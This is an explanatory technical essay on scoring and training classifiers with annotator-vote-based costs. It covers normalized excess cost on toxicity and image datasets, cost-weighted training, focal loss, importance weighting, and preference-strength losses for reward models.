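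The classifiers in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) show how far cost-weighted scores can diverge from a count of mistakes. The team kept only 10% of the non-toxic comments for training, which made the classifiers quicker to flag comments. One version of RoBERTa caught 89% of the positive labels across six kinds of toxicity, but only 38% of its flags were correct. For every 100 positive labels, it missed 11 and raised 143 false alarms, a total of 154 mistakes. A classifier that never flags anything would make only 100 mistakes, but its F2 would be 0, compared with about 0.70 for this version of RoBERTa.

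Kang and Mussmann warn that a classifier can be nearly optimal under F2 and still have a high excess cost. Someone who prefers F2 could reply that if missing a toxic comment is four times as bad as deleting a harmless one, a classifier that is nearly optimal under NEC may leave too much abuse online. The correlation of 0.02 shows that the two scores assume different costs, but not which costs are right.

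Ferrer separately objects that, between two classifiers with the same total cost, F2 favours the one that flags more examples, whether or not the flags are correct. *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) argues for choosing the costs openly and reporting the expected cost instead. That seems right for moderation too, where a stated factor of four is easier to dispute than one built into a formula.

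### How the conversion moves the score

NEC also depends on how votes are converted into costs. For the word-count classifier on Jigsaw, it is 1.76% with smoothed log-odds, 1.63% with the vote margin and 0.86% with entropy, which gives contested comments very little weight. For the frozen network on Turkey, it is 4.16%, 4.60% and 3.57% respectively, so switching from log-odds to the margin lowers NEC on Jigsaw but raises it on Turkey. Squaring the distance to the cut-off lowers NEC from 14.8% to 13.5% on NHANES, and squaring the costs lowers it from 10.4% to 9.3% on iNaturalist.

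The ranking of the classifiers hardly changes with the vote conversion. Its correlation with the default ranking is at least 0.99 for every alternative except squared distance on NHANES, where it is 0.80. A developer comparing classifiers on one set of votes can therefore use any of the three conversions without much risk. The absolute score changes more. Kang and Mussmann's main result is that the error rate on Jigsaw is three times NEC, but with entropy the ratio is six for the same classifier and the same mistakes.

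Two classifiers may thus be equally good even if one paper reports an NEC of 0.86% and another reports 1.76%. The NEC of the baseline that always gives the same answer also changes with the conversion. Using entropy would probably lower it too, because the contested toxic comments would lose weight. Anyone who switches conversions therefore has to recalculate the baseline.

### What to report beside NEC

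The NEC of the better constant answer is the easiest and most useful addition. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) formalizes a similar idea. A score has a "constant baseline" if a classifier that ignores its input gets the same expected result however many examples it flags. Balanced accuracy has this property because the expected result is always 50%. Accuracy, F1 and NEC lack it, and on Jigsaw NEC would range from about 3% for flagging nothing to 97% for flagging everything.

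Ferrer divides a classifier's cost by that of a baseline, the best constant answer. A result above 1 means the classifier does worse than always giving that answer. Ferrer calls this "normalized expected cost" and, confusingly, also abbreviates it to NEC. By this measure, the frozen RoBERTa classifier would score about 1.2 on Jigsaw and the word-count classifier about 0.65.

A single total also doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. If toxic comments account for about 2.7% of the total cost on Jigsaw, a classifier with an NEC of 1.76% could be missing as much as 65% of that cost and raising no costly false alarms, or it could be catching nearly all the toxic comments and deleting many harmless ones. Reporting NEC separately for each category would distinguish these cases. A classifier that always gives the same answer would also average 50% across the two categories.

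The Arabic data show that such differences occur in practice. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, two families of models reached similar macro-F1 scores on the mixed-dialect test set (0.80 and 0.77 on average) through opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, most often ones that a single annotator had also called sexist. The study examined 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had the majority label "not sexist", and 14 of them had one vote for "sexist". With three votes and the vote margin as the cost, flagging one of these 14 incurs a third of the maximum cost. NEC therefore reduces the penalty but still counts the prediction as wrong. Results broken down by vote split would show how many of a model's "mistakes" match a dissenting annotator's label.

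Readers also need to know how the costs are distributed. Kang and Mussmann plot a histogram for each dataset, which shows how many examples have costs near zero. A comment with a tied vote, for example, has zero cost, so misclassifying it adds to the error rate but not to NEC. Costs based on log-odds depend on how many people voted, so a report that uses them should also include the number of votes per example.

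When people can't agree on how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging a classifier's regret over the range of costs that experts consider plausible. Their method is for classifiers that output probabilities, but a developer could do something similar with NEC by multiplying the costs of all toxic comments by each of several factors. On Jigsaw, a factor of 10 would raise the inferred NEC of never flagging anything from about 3% to 22%, and at a factor of about 36, never flagging and always flagging would be equally bad. A classifier that beats both of these and its rivals over the whole plausible range is a safe choice. If the best option changes within the range, the developer has to decide how bad a missed toxic comment is before choosing a classifier.

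## Whether training on the costs improves classifiers

Training a classifier on the costs used to score it has usually made little difference in practice. A developer may want to try it because ordinary training treats mistakes on 6–4 and 10–0 comments alike, although smoothed log-odds give the 10–0 comment seven times the cost. Giving unanimous comments more weight in training might help the classifier get more of them right and so lower its normalized excess cost (NEC).

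### Ways to train on costs

Cost-weighted training multiplies each example's penalty by its unsigned cost. If q is the predicted probability of "toxic", a 10–0 comment adds −2.40 ln q to the total penalty and a 6–4 comment adds −0.34 ln q. The unanimous comment therefore moves the classifier further at each training step.

Resampling changes how often an example appears instead of how much it counts. Kang and Mussmann draw a new training set of the same size, selecting examples with probability proportional to their cost. They also test a method from *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting* (Zadrozny, Langford and Abe, 2003). It keeps each example with a probability equal to its cost divided by the highest cost in the data. If 2.40 is the highest cost, every 10–0 comment stays, along with 46% of the 8–2 comments and 14% of the 6–4 comments. The developer repeats this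 several times, trains a classifier on each sample and combines the classifiers' answers.

A cruder option is to keep only the clearest examples. Kang and Mussmann tried keeping the 30%, 50% and 70% of examples with the highest costs. Both here and when they drew examples in proportion to cost, they selected from each category separately so that the share of toxic comments stayed the same. Fixing the share changes what the classifier learns to minimise. If toxic comments make up 8% of the data but only 2.7% of the total cost, as the earlier estimate for Jigsaw suggests, keeping their share at 8% gives them about three times the weight that their costs justify.

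Elkan's approach trains the classifier as usual, then moves the cut-off away from 50% according to the average cost of a mistake in each category. Regression on Δ replaces the yes-or-no label with the signed cost. The classifier learns to predict this cost by minimising the squared error, and it outputs "toxic" if the prediction is positive.

### Early results

In *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) trained a program to label the words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on. They estimated how often people confuse each pair of tags from 500 tweets that two annotators had both labelled. The program used a perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts itself whenever it gets a word wrong. Plank and colleagues multiplied each adjustment by 1 minus the probability that the two annotators would confuse the right tag with the predicted one.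 So confusing a preposition with a particle, as people often do with the "out" in "come out to", led to a smaller adjustment than mistaking a noun for a verb.

Accuracy rose by between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of three test sets and three versions of the algorithm. The largest gain, from 82.7% to 83.6%, was on the test set that the team also used to choose the number of training rounds. The new tags slightly improved a program that divides sentences into phrases and gave mixed results for one that finds names.

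Even gains this small are surprising, because the weights can hardly have varied. The annotators agreed on 88% of the words, which leaves 12% for all confusions, and the paper's formula averages the two directions of each confusion. Unless the team calculated the probabilities separately within each tag, no pair of tags could have a confusion probability above 6%, so no weight could be below 0.94. The weights were also set for pairs of tags, not individual words, so mistagging a clear preposition counted no more than making the same mistake on a doubtful one.

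*Noise or additional information?* (Jamison and Gurevych, 2015) used the agreement on each individual example. It compared several training methods on five language tasks with 5 to 10 votes per example. The table gives scores on all test examples, as correlations for political bias and sadness, which annotators had rated on a scale, and as F1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Majority or average label | Low-agreement examples removed | Soft labels |
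|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias in sentences | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| Correct word stems | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.450 |

Jamison and Gurevych report that filtering helped significantly in four of the five tasks, but for political bias it helped only on contested test examples, where the correlation rose from 0.144 to 0.210. Removing more examples soon hurt performance. With a stricter limit, the correlation for sadness fell to 0.326, probably because the training set was already tiny (the whole dataset had 100 headlines).

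In three of the four tasks, classifiers improved more on contested test examples than on easy ones, although the theory of hard case bias predicts that removing contested examples will help on easy ones. This may be partly because, when the researchers had several filtering limits to choose from, they picked the one that worked best on contested examples in separate development data.

On three tasks, they also tried something close to cost-weighted training, keeping the majority label but weighting it by how much the annotators agreed. F1 went from 0.797 to 0.799 for word stems, from 0.513 to 0.493 for inference, and from 0.790 to 0.797 for parts of speech. None of these changes was a significant improvement.

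Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict between the poor results for soft labels and the later successes, including those of Kurniawan and colleagues. Jamison and Gurevych scored single answers, while most of the later gains were in predicting the distribution of votes. For word stems and inference, Jamison and Gurevych also used support vector machines, which learn which side of a boundary an example belongs on but not how probable each answer is, so these classifiers could not have reproduced a 60/40 split.

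Whether soft labels help also depends on how accurate the annotators are. Ipeirotis and colleagues simulated annotators and gave each training example five votes. Soft labels beat majority labels on all eight datasets when annotators were right 60% of the time, but the advantage disappeared when they were right 80% of the time. A majority of five is right 68% of the time with the less accurate annotators and 94% with the more accurate ones, so taking the majority loses little useful information when annotators are good.

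Later work on medical images reports small gains from weighting labels by annotator agreement. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) asked ten pathology experts to mark dividing cells in microscope images, and weighted each cell by how many experts had marked it. The weights raised average accuracy from 87% to 88%. When the experts corrected a computer's suggestions instead of marking cells unaided, accuracy was 91% with or without the weights.

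In *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2022) weighted each abnormality on a chest X-ray by how many of three radiologists had marked it. Mean average precision, their detection score, rose from 0.190 to 0.200. But they also merged the radiologists' overlapping marks into one, which the comparison system did not do, so the merging may have produced some or all of the gain.

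### Kang and Mussmann's tests

All these studies scored their classifiers without costs, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only in a cost-weighted score. Kang and Mussmann trained and scored on the same costs, which should favour cost-based training. The table gives the NEC in percent, averaged over ten runs, for the word-count classifier on Jigsaw, decision trees on NHANES, frozen image networks on Turkey and iNaturalist, and logistic regression on the synthetic data.

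| Training method | Jigsaw | NHANES | Turkey | iNaturalist | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.76 | 14.83 | 4.16 | 10.39 | 0.50 |
| Cost-weighted | 1.79 | 14.46 | 3.55 | 11.08 | 0.40 |
| Cost-weighted, calibrated | 1.78 | 14.89 | 3.61 | 10.19 | 0.46 |
| Zadrozny resampling | 2.34 | 14.48 | – | – | 0.78 |
| Elkan threshold | 1.77 | 15.29 | 3.67 | 10.38 | 0.56 |
| Regression on Δ | 1.91 | 14.58 | 3.62 | 10.56 | 0.26 |
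| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 5.13 | 26.92 | 7.09 | 17.99 | 0.51 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 97.34 | 82.11 | 95.25 | 90.26 | 17.99 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 97.19 | 84.95 | 94.30 | 90.24 | 45.51 |

Calibrated weighting first adjusts the costs with a fitted curve. Drawing examples in proportion to cost and keeping only the clearest ones also made classifiers slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others.

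No method beats standard training on every real dataset. The largest gain from cost weighting is 0.61 percentage points, on Turkey, and the largest loss is 0.69, on iNaturalist. The test sets have about 800 and 1,000 images, so these differences amount to roughly five and seven images of average cost. In both cases, the 95% confidence intervals for standard and cost-weighted training overlap.

Kang and Mussmann ran four cost-based methods from the table on Turkey, and all four did better than standard training. But the Elkan threshold, which doesn't change how the classifier learns, achieved four-fifths of the gain from cost weighting. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better cut-off.

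Zadrozny resampling did clearly worse than standard training on Jigsaw, perhaps because it discarded too much data. Some Jigsaw comments have thousands of votes. A comment with 1,000 unanimous votes would have a cost of 6.9, and with such a comment in the data, the method would keep a 10–0 comment only 35% of the time.

On iNaturalist, cost weighting raised NEC from 10.39% to 11.08% with the frozen network, but lowered it from 9.34% to 8.77% when the whole network was fine-tuned. Kang and Mussmann suggest that the effect reversed because fine-tuning lets the network learn features that predict the costs. The reversal could also be partly due to chance, since both changes are small compared with the variation between runs. Fine-tuning itself had a larger effect than any of the cost-based methods, and on Turkey it nearly halved NEC without using the costs.

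Kang and Mussmann also let the classifiers skip the examples they were least confident about, as a site might do by sending doubtful comments to a moderator. On Turkey, cost weighting helped when the classifier had to answer more than about 70% of the examples, but hurt when it answered only the half it was most confident about. On iNaturalist, cost weighting raised the frozen network's NEC no matter how many examples the network could skip. So a site that relies on human moderators for hard cases would have even less reason to use cost weights.

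### The focal-loss collapse

Focal loss was the one method that failed badly. It multiplies each example's penalty by (1 − q)^γ, where q is now the probability the classifier gives the correct label. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.0025 for an example the classifier gets right with 95% confidence and 0.16, 64 times as much, for one it gets right with 60% confidence. Developers use focal loss to shift training toward hard examples, especially when one category is rare.

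Kang and Mussmann blame this feature for the collapse. The examples a classifier is confident about tend to be those annotators agreed on, so focal loss gives the least weight to the examples that matter most for NEC. This could explain a somewhat higher NEC, but not why the classifiers put nearly everything in one category.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss leads to the same ideal decisions as ordinary cross-entropy for every value of γ. Focal loss distorts the predicted probabilities but preserves their order. In a yes-or-no task, it makes the classifier less confident than it should be but doesn't move the predicted probability across 50%.

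The theorem assumes a flexible classifier, and a word-count classifier is not very flexible, but that doesn't easily explain the collapse. If 8% of comments are toxic, a classifier that ignores its input minimizes focal loss at γ = 2 by giving every comment about a 29% probability of being toxic, so it would still answer "not toxic". An NEC of 97% on Jigsaw implies that the classifier answered "toxic" for almost every comment. A programming error or a training failure seems more likely than Kang and Mussmann's explanation, and these results are weak evidence about focal loss in general.

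### Why the gains are small

Consider a group of comments that a classifier can't tell apart, so that it has to give all of them the same answer. Ordinary training on majority labels leads it to predict the share of the group labelled "toxic", and it answers "toxic" if that share is above one half. Cost-weighted training leads it to predict

q = total cost of the "toxic" comments / total cost of all the comments.

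This is above one half exactly when the signed costs add up to a positive number, which is when "toxic" is the lower-cost answer. Scott proves more generally that, if extreme costs are rare enough, a classifier whose weighted penalty approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible misclassification cost. Cost-weighted training therefore optimizes for the right target, but it helps only if ordinary training optimizes for a different one.

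The two can differ. Suppose 60% of the comments in the group have votes split 4–6, for a margin of −0.2, and 40% have votes split 10–0, for a margin of +1. The average margin is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.28. The table shows what four training methods would ideally learn about the group.

| Training target | What the classifier predicts | Answer | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 40% toxic | Not toxic | 40% | 77% |
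| Majority labels weighted by margin | 77% toxic | Toxic | 60% | 23% |
| Soft labels | 64% toxic | Toxic | 60% | 23% |
| Regression on the margin | Δ = 0.28 | Toxic | 60% | 23% |

The last three methods give the same answer in the ideal case. A comment's margin is 2p − 1, where p is its vote fraction, so the average margin is twice the average vote fraction minus 1. It is positive exactly when the average vote fraction is above one half. Soft-label training predicts this average vote fraction, so it gives the decision boundary that minimises a margin-based cost without any weights.

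Weighting by smoothed log-odds can favor a different label than training on soft labels. Suppose 35% of the comments in a group have votes of 10–0 (toxic to not toxic) and the other 65% have votes of 2–8. The average margin is −0.04, so soft labels favor "not toxic", but the average log-odds is +0.13, so weighting by log-odds favors "toxic". Such groups are almost evenly balanced by either measure, so the choice between them rarely changes the total cost much.

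Training on majority labels also gives the same boundary as training on the costs if the votes are independent draws with a probability that depends only on the input. Suppose each comment in a group has a 60% chance of getting a "toxic" vote from any annotator. With three votes each, about 65% of the comments get a "toxic" majority and the average margin is 0.2, so both methods predict "toxic". If the probability is below one half, both predict "not toxic". The costs still vary from comment to comment, but only because of which annotators happened to vote.

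Ties are a small exception. Kang and Mussmann's formula for standard training labels a tied vote "toxic", while cost weighting gives it no weight. With four votes per comment, standard training would therefore ideally produce a classifier that flags any comment more than about 39% of annotators would call toxic. Cost weighting corrects this, but it did not lower the NEC on Jigsaw, where many comments have few votes.

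The methods differ substantially only if look-alike comments get different votes from annotators and the larger group is the more contested one. If most comments in a group have 4–6 votes and between 17% and 50% have 10–0 votes, cost weighting reverses the answer. If the larger group is unanimous, no smaller group can outweigh it. The 60/40 example could arise if a classifier missed a slur with altered spelling that every annotator recognised. The opposite is probably more common on Jigsaw, where toxic comments tend to be the contested ones. Cost weighting would then make the classifier flag fewer comments.

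Monetary costs often conflict with the more likely label. Suppose a bank classifier sees 5,000-euro transfers of which 2% are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs the full amount and a false alarm costs 10 euros. The average signed cost favours investigation by 0.02 × 5,000 − 0.98 × 10 ≈ 90 euros, although 98% of the transfers are legitimate. Using data from several areas of application, Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues (2022) found in *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning* that training on each example's own cost, instead of one cost per category, improved cost-based scores and worsened ordinary ones. This trade-off is to be expected when costs move the classifier's boundary. A vote-based cost seldom moves it, because the same votes determine both the label and the cost, and the cost is lowest where the label is most doubtful.

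Even where the ideal boundaries coincide, the extra votes can help when data are scarce. Suppose five similar comments get three votes each, and 60% of annotators would call each comment toxic. Taking the majority label of each comment, then the majority of those five labels, gives "toxic" 76% of the time. Pooling all 15 votes, as margin weighting in effect does, raises this to 79%. The advantage shrinks as the training set grows, and Jigsaw has 1.8 million comments.

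### Whether the input predicts the cost

Kang and Mussmann suggest a different explanation for their results, that training on costs helps to the extent that a classifier can predict the size of the cost from the input. Cost weighting reduced NEC by a fifth on the synthetic data, where the input almost completely determines the cost, and had inconsistent effects on the real datasets, where the input determines the cost less closely. They present this as a candidate principle and say that testing it would require directly measuring how predictable the cost is.

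Disagreement among annotators is at least partly predictable. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict which photographs of the back of the eye doctors would disagree about. Doctors had graded the photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and on more than 20% of them they disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist. The best model ranked a high-disagreement image above a low-disagreement one 78.1% of the time (a ROC AUC of 0.781).

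A model trained directly on disagreement did better than one that first predicted the distribution of grades and then calculated how spread out it was (78.1% against 76.6% for the best version). Raghu and colleagues attribute this to doctors often knowing things that are not in the image, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical images, but because of their histories, every doctor gives the first a low grade and the second a high grade. A model that predicts grades from the image would predict an even split, which implies high disagreement, although the doctors agree about each patient.

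The same example shows why predictable costs are not enough. The size of the cost is high for both patients, so a model could predict it perfectly from the image. But the signed costs average to zero, so cost weighting gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Predictability does not move the ideal boundary in less symmetrical cases either. If the input fixes the size of the cost, all look-alike examples have the same cost c, and

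average Δ = c × (share labelled "yes" − share labelled "no").

The sign then always matches the more common label, so ordinary training and cost weighting have the same goal. In the 60/40 example, however, cost weighting reduces the NEC from 77% to 23%, even though the classifier can't predict the cost at all within the group. The ideal boundary depends on whether the size of the cost is linked to the label among examples that look the same.

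The gain on the synthetic data must therefore have another source. The costs there help the classifier find the same boundary more precisely. Random noise gives some examples the wrong label, but only near the boundary, where the costs are tiny, so weighting by cost lets the classifier nearly ignore those labels. Regression on Δ does even better because it learns from the full signed cost, which in this dataset is a linear function of the input plus a little noise. Its NEC is 0.26%, close to the best possible 0.25%.

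Predictable costs can also help a classifier that is too simple to fit the data. If a straight line can't separate the categories everywhere, weighting can shift its mistakes to regions where they cost less. This partly supports Kang and Mussmann's principle for frozen networks with a linear classifier on top. But it makes the iNaturalist result harder to explain, because there the weights hurt the simple classifier and helped the flexible one.

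A developer could test whether the boundary differs by training one model on majority labels and another on Δ, then checking the examples they classify differently. If the total cost of those examples is small, no weighting scheme that aims at the same boundary is likely to help much.

### Weights that fade during training

The weights may also have little lasting effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, counting mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to how many test images the network classified as dogs. The same happened when the researchers mislabeled 5% of the training images.

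The effect fades because a large network can eventually get every training example right, so it no longer has to choose which mistakes to make. It can then reduce the penalty further just by becoming more confident. If z is the network's score for the correct label, the penalty for a confident answer is roughly e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

A weight of 256 is thus equivalent to lowering the score by ln 256, or about 5.5, which matters when z is 3 but not when it is 300. Xu, Ye and Ruan give a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reaches the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

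Some changes to training preserve the weights' influence. Byrd and Lipton found that it partly survives with L2 regularization, which penalises large network parameters and so limits the network's confidence. They object that the weights' effect then depends on an unrelated setting. Removing examples from one category changed the predictions even when weighting did not. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes penalties that shrink more slowly than e^(−z) as confidence grows. If the penalty is 1/z, for instance, doubling the weight has the same effect as halving the score z, which matters however large z is.

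Kang and Mussmann suggest that cost weighting may fail because the weights' effect fades during training, but this explains little of their main table, where the results come from decision trees and linear classifiers with L2 regularization. On Jigsaw and NHANES, the classifiers are also too simple to fit every training label. Fading may better explain results from fully trained networks, yet on iNaturalist cost weighting did better after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually stops long before the weights' effect fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the usual three or four passes of fine-tuning.

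Soft labels are less vulnerable to this problem. The penalty for a 6–4 comment is lowest at a prediction of 60%, so a network can't keep reducing it by becoming more confident. Regression on Δ also has a fixed target for each example. A developer training a large network for a long time therefore has good reason to put the votes in the target instead of the weight.

### Preference strength in reward models

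Chatbot developers use a similar kind of cost when they train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. An annotator sees two answers to the same request, picks the better one and often says how much better it is. The choice gives the sign of Δ, and the strength of the preference gives its size.

The standard penalty is −ln σ(d), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns this gap into a probability. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) subtracts a margin m that grows with the strength of the preference. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the penalty by the strength instead, which is cost-weighted training in its plain form:

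margin loss = −ln σ(d − m), scaled loss = −m × ln σ(d).

A margin and a scaling factor work similarly when the model already scores the right answer much higher than the wrong one, because subtracting a margin of 1 then multiplies the small penalty by about e, or 2.7. They differ most when the model scores the wrong answer much higher. The margin then adds a nearly constant amount to the penalty and hardly changes the next training step, while a scaling factor of 3 triples it. Scaling therefore does more to correct serious mistakes, but it also gives more influence to an annotator who clicked the wrong answer and called it much better.

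Both papers report benefits. In Meta's tests, the margin made the reward model somewhat more accurate, mainly on pairs whose answers differed clearly in quality. In Nvidia's, the scaled loss did better than both the standard loss and the margin loss. These results are more encouraging than those for toxicity and images, possibly because a strength rating adds information that a single choice between two answers lacks. With ten votes on a comment, the soft label already contains the information in the vote margin.
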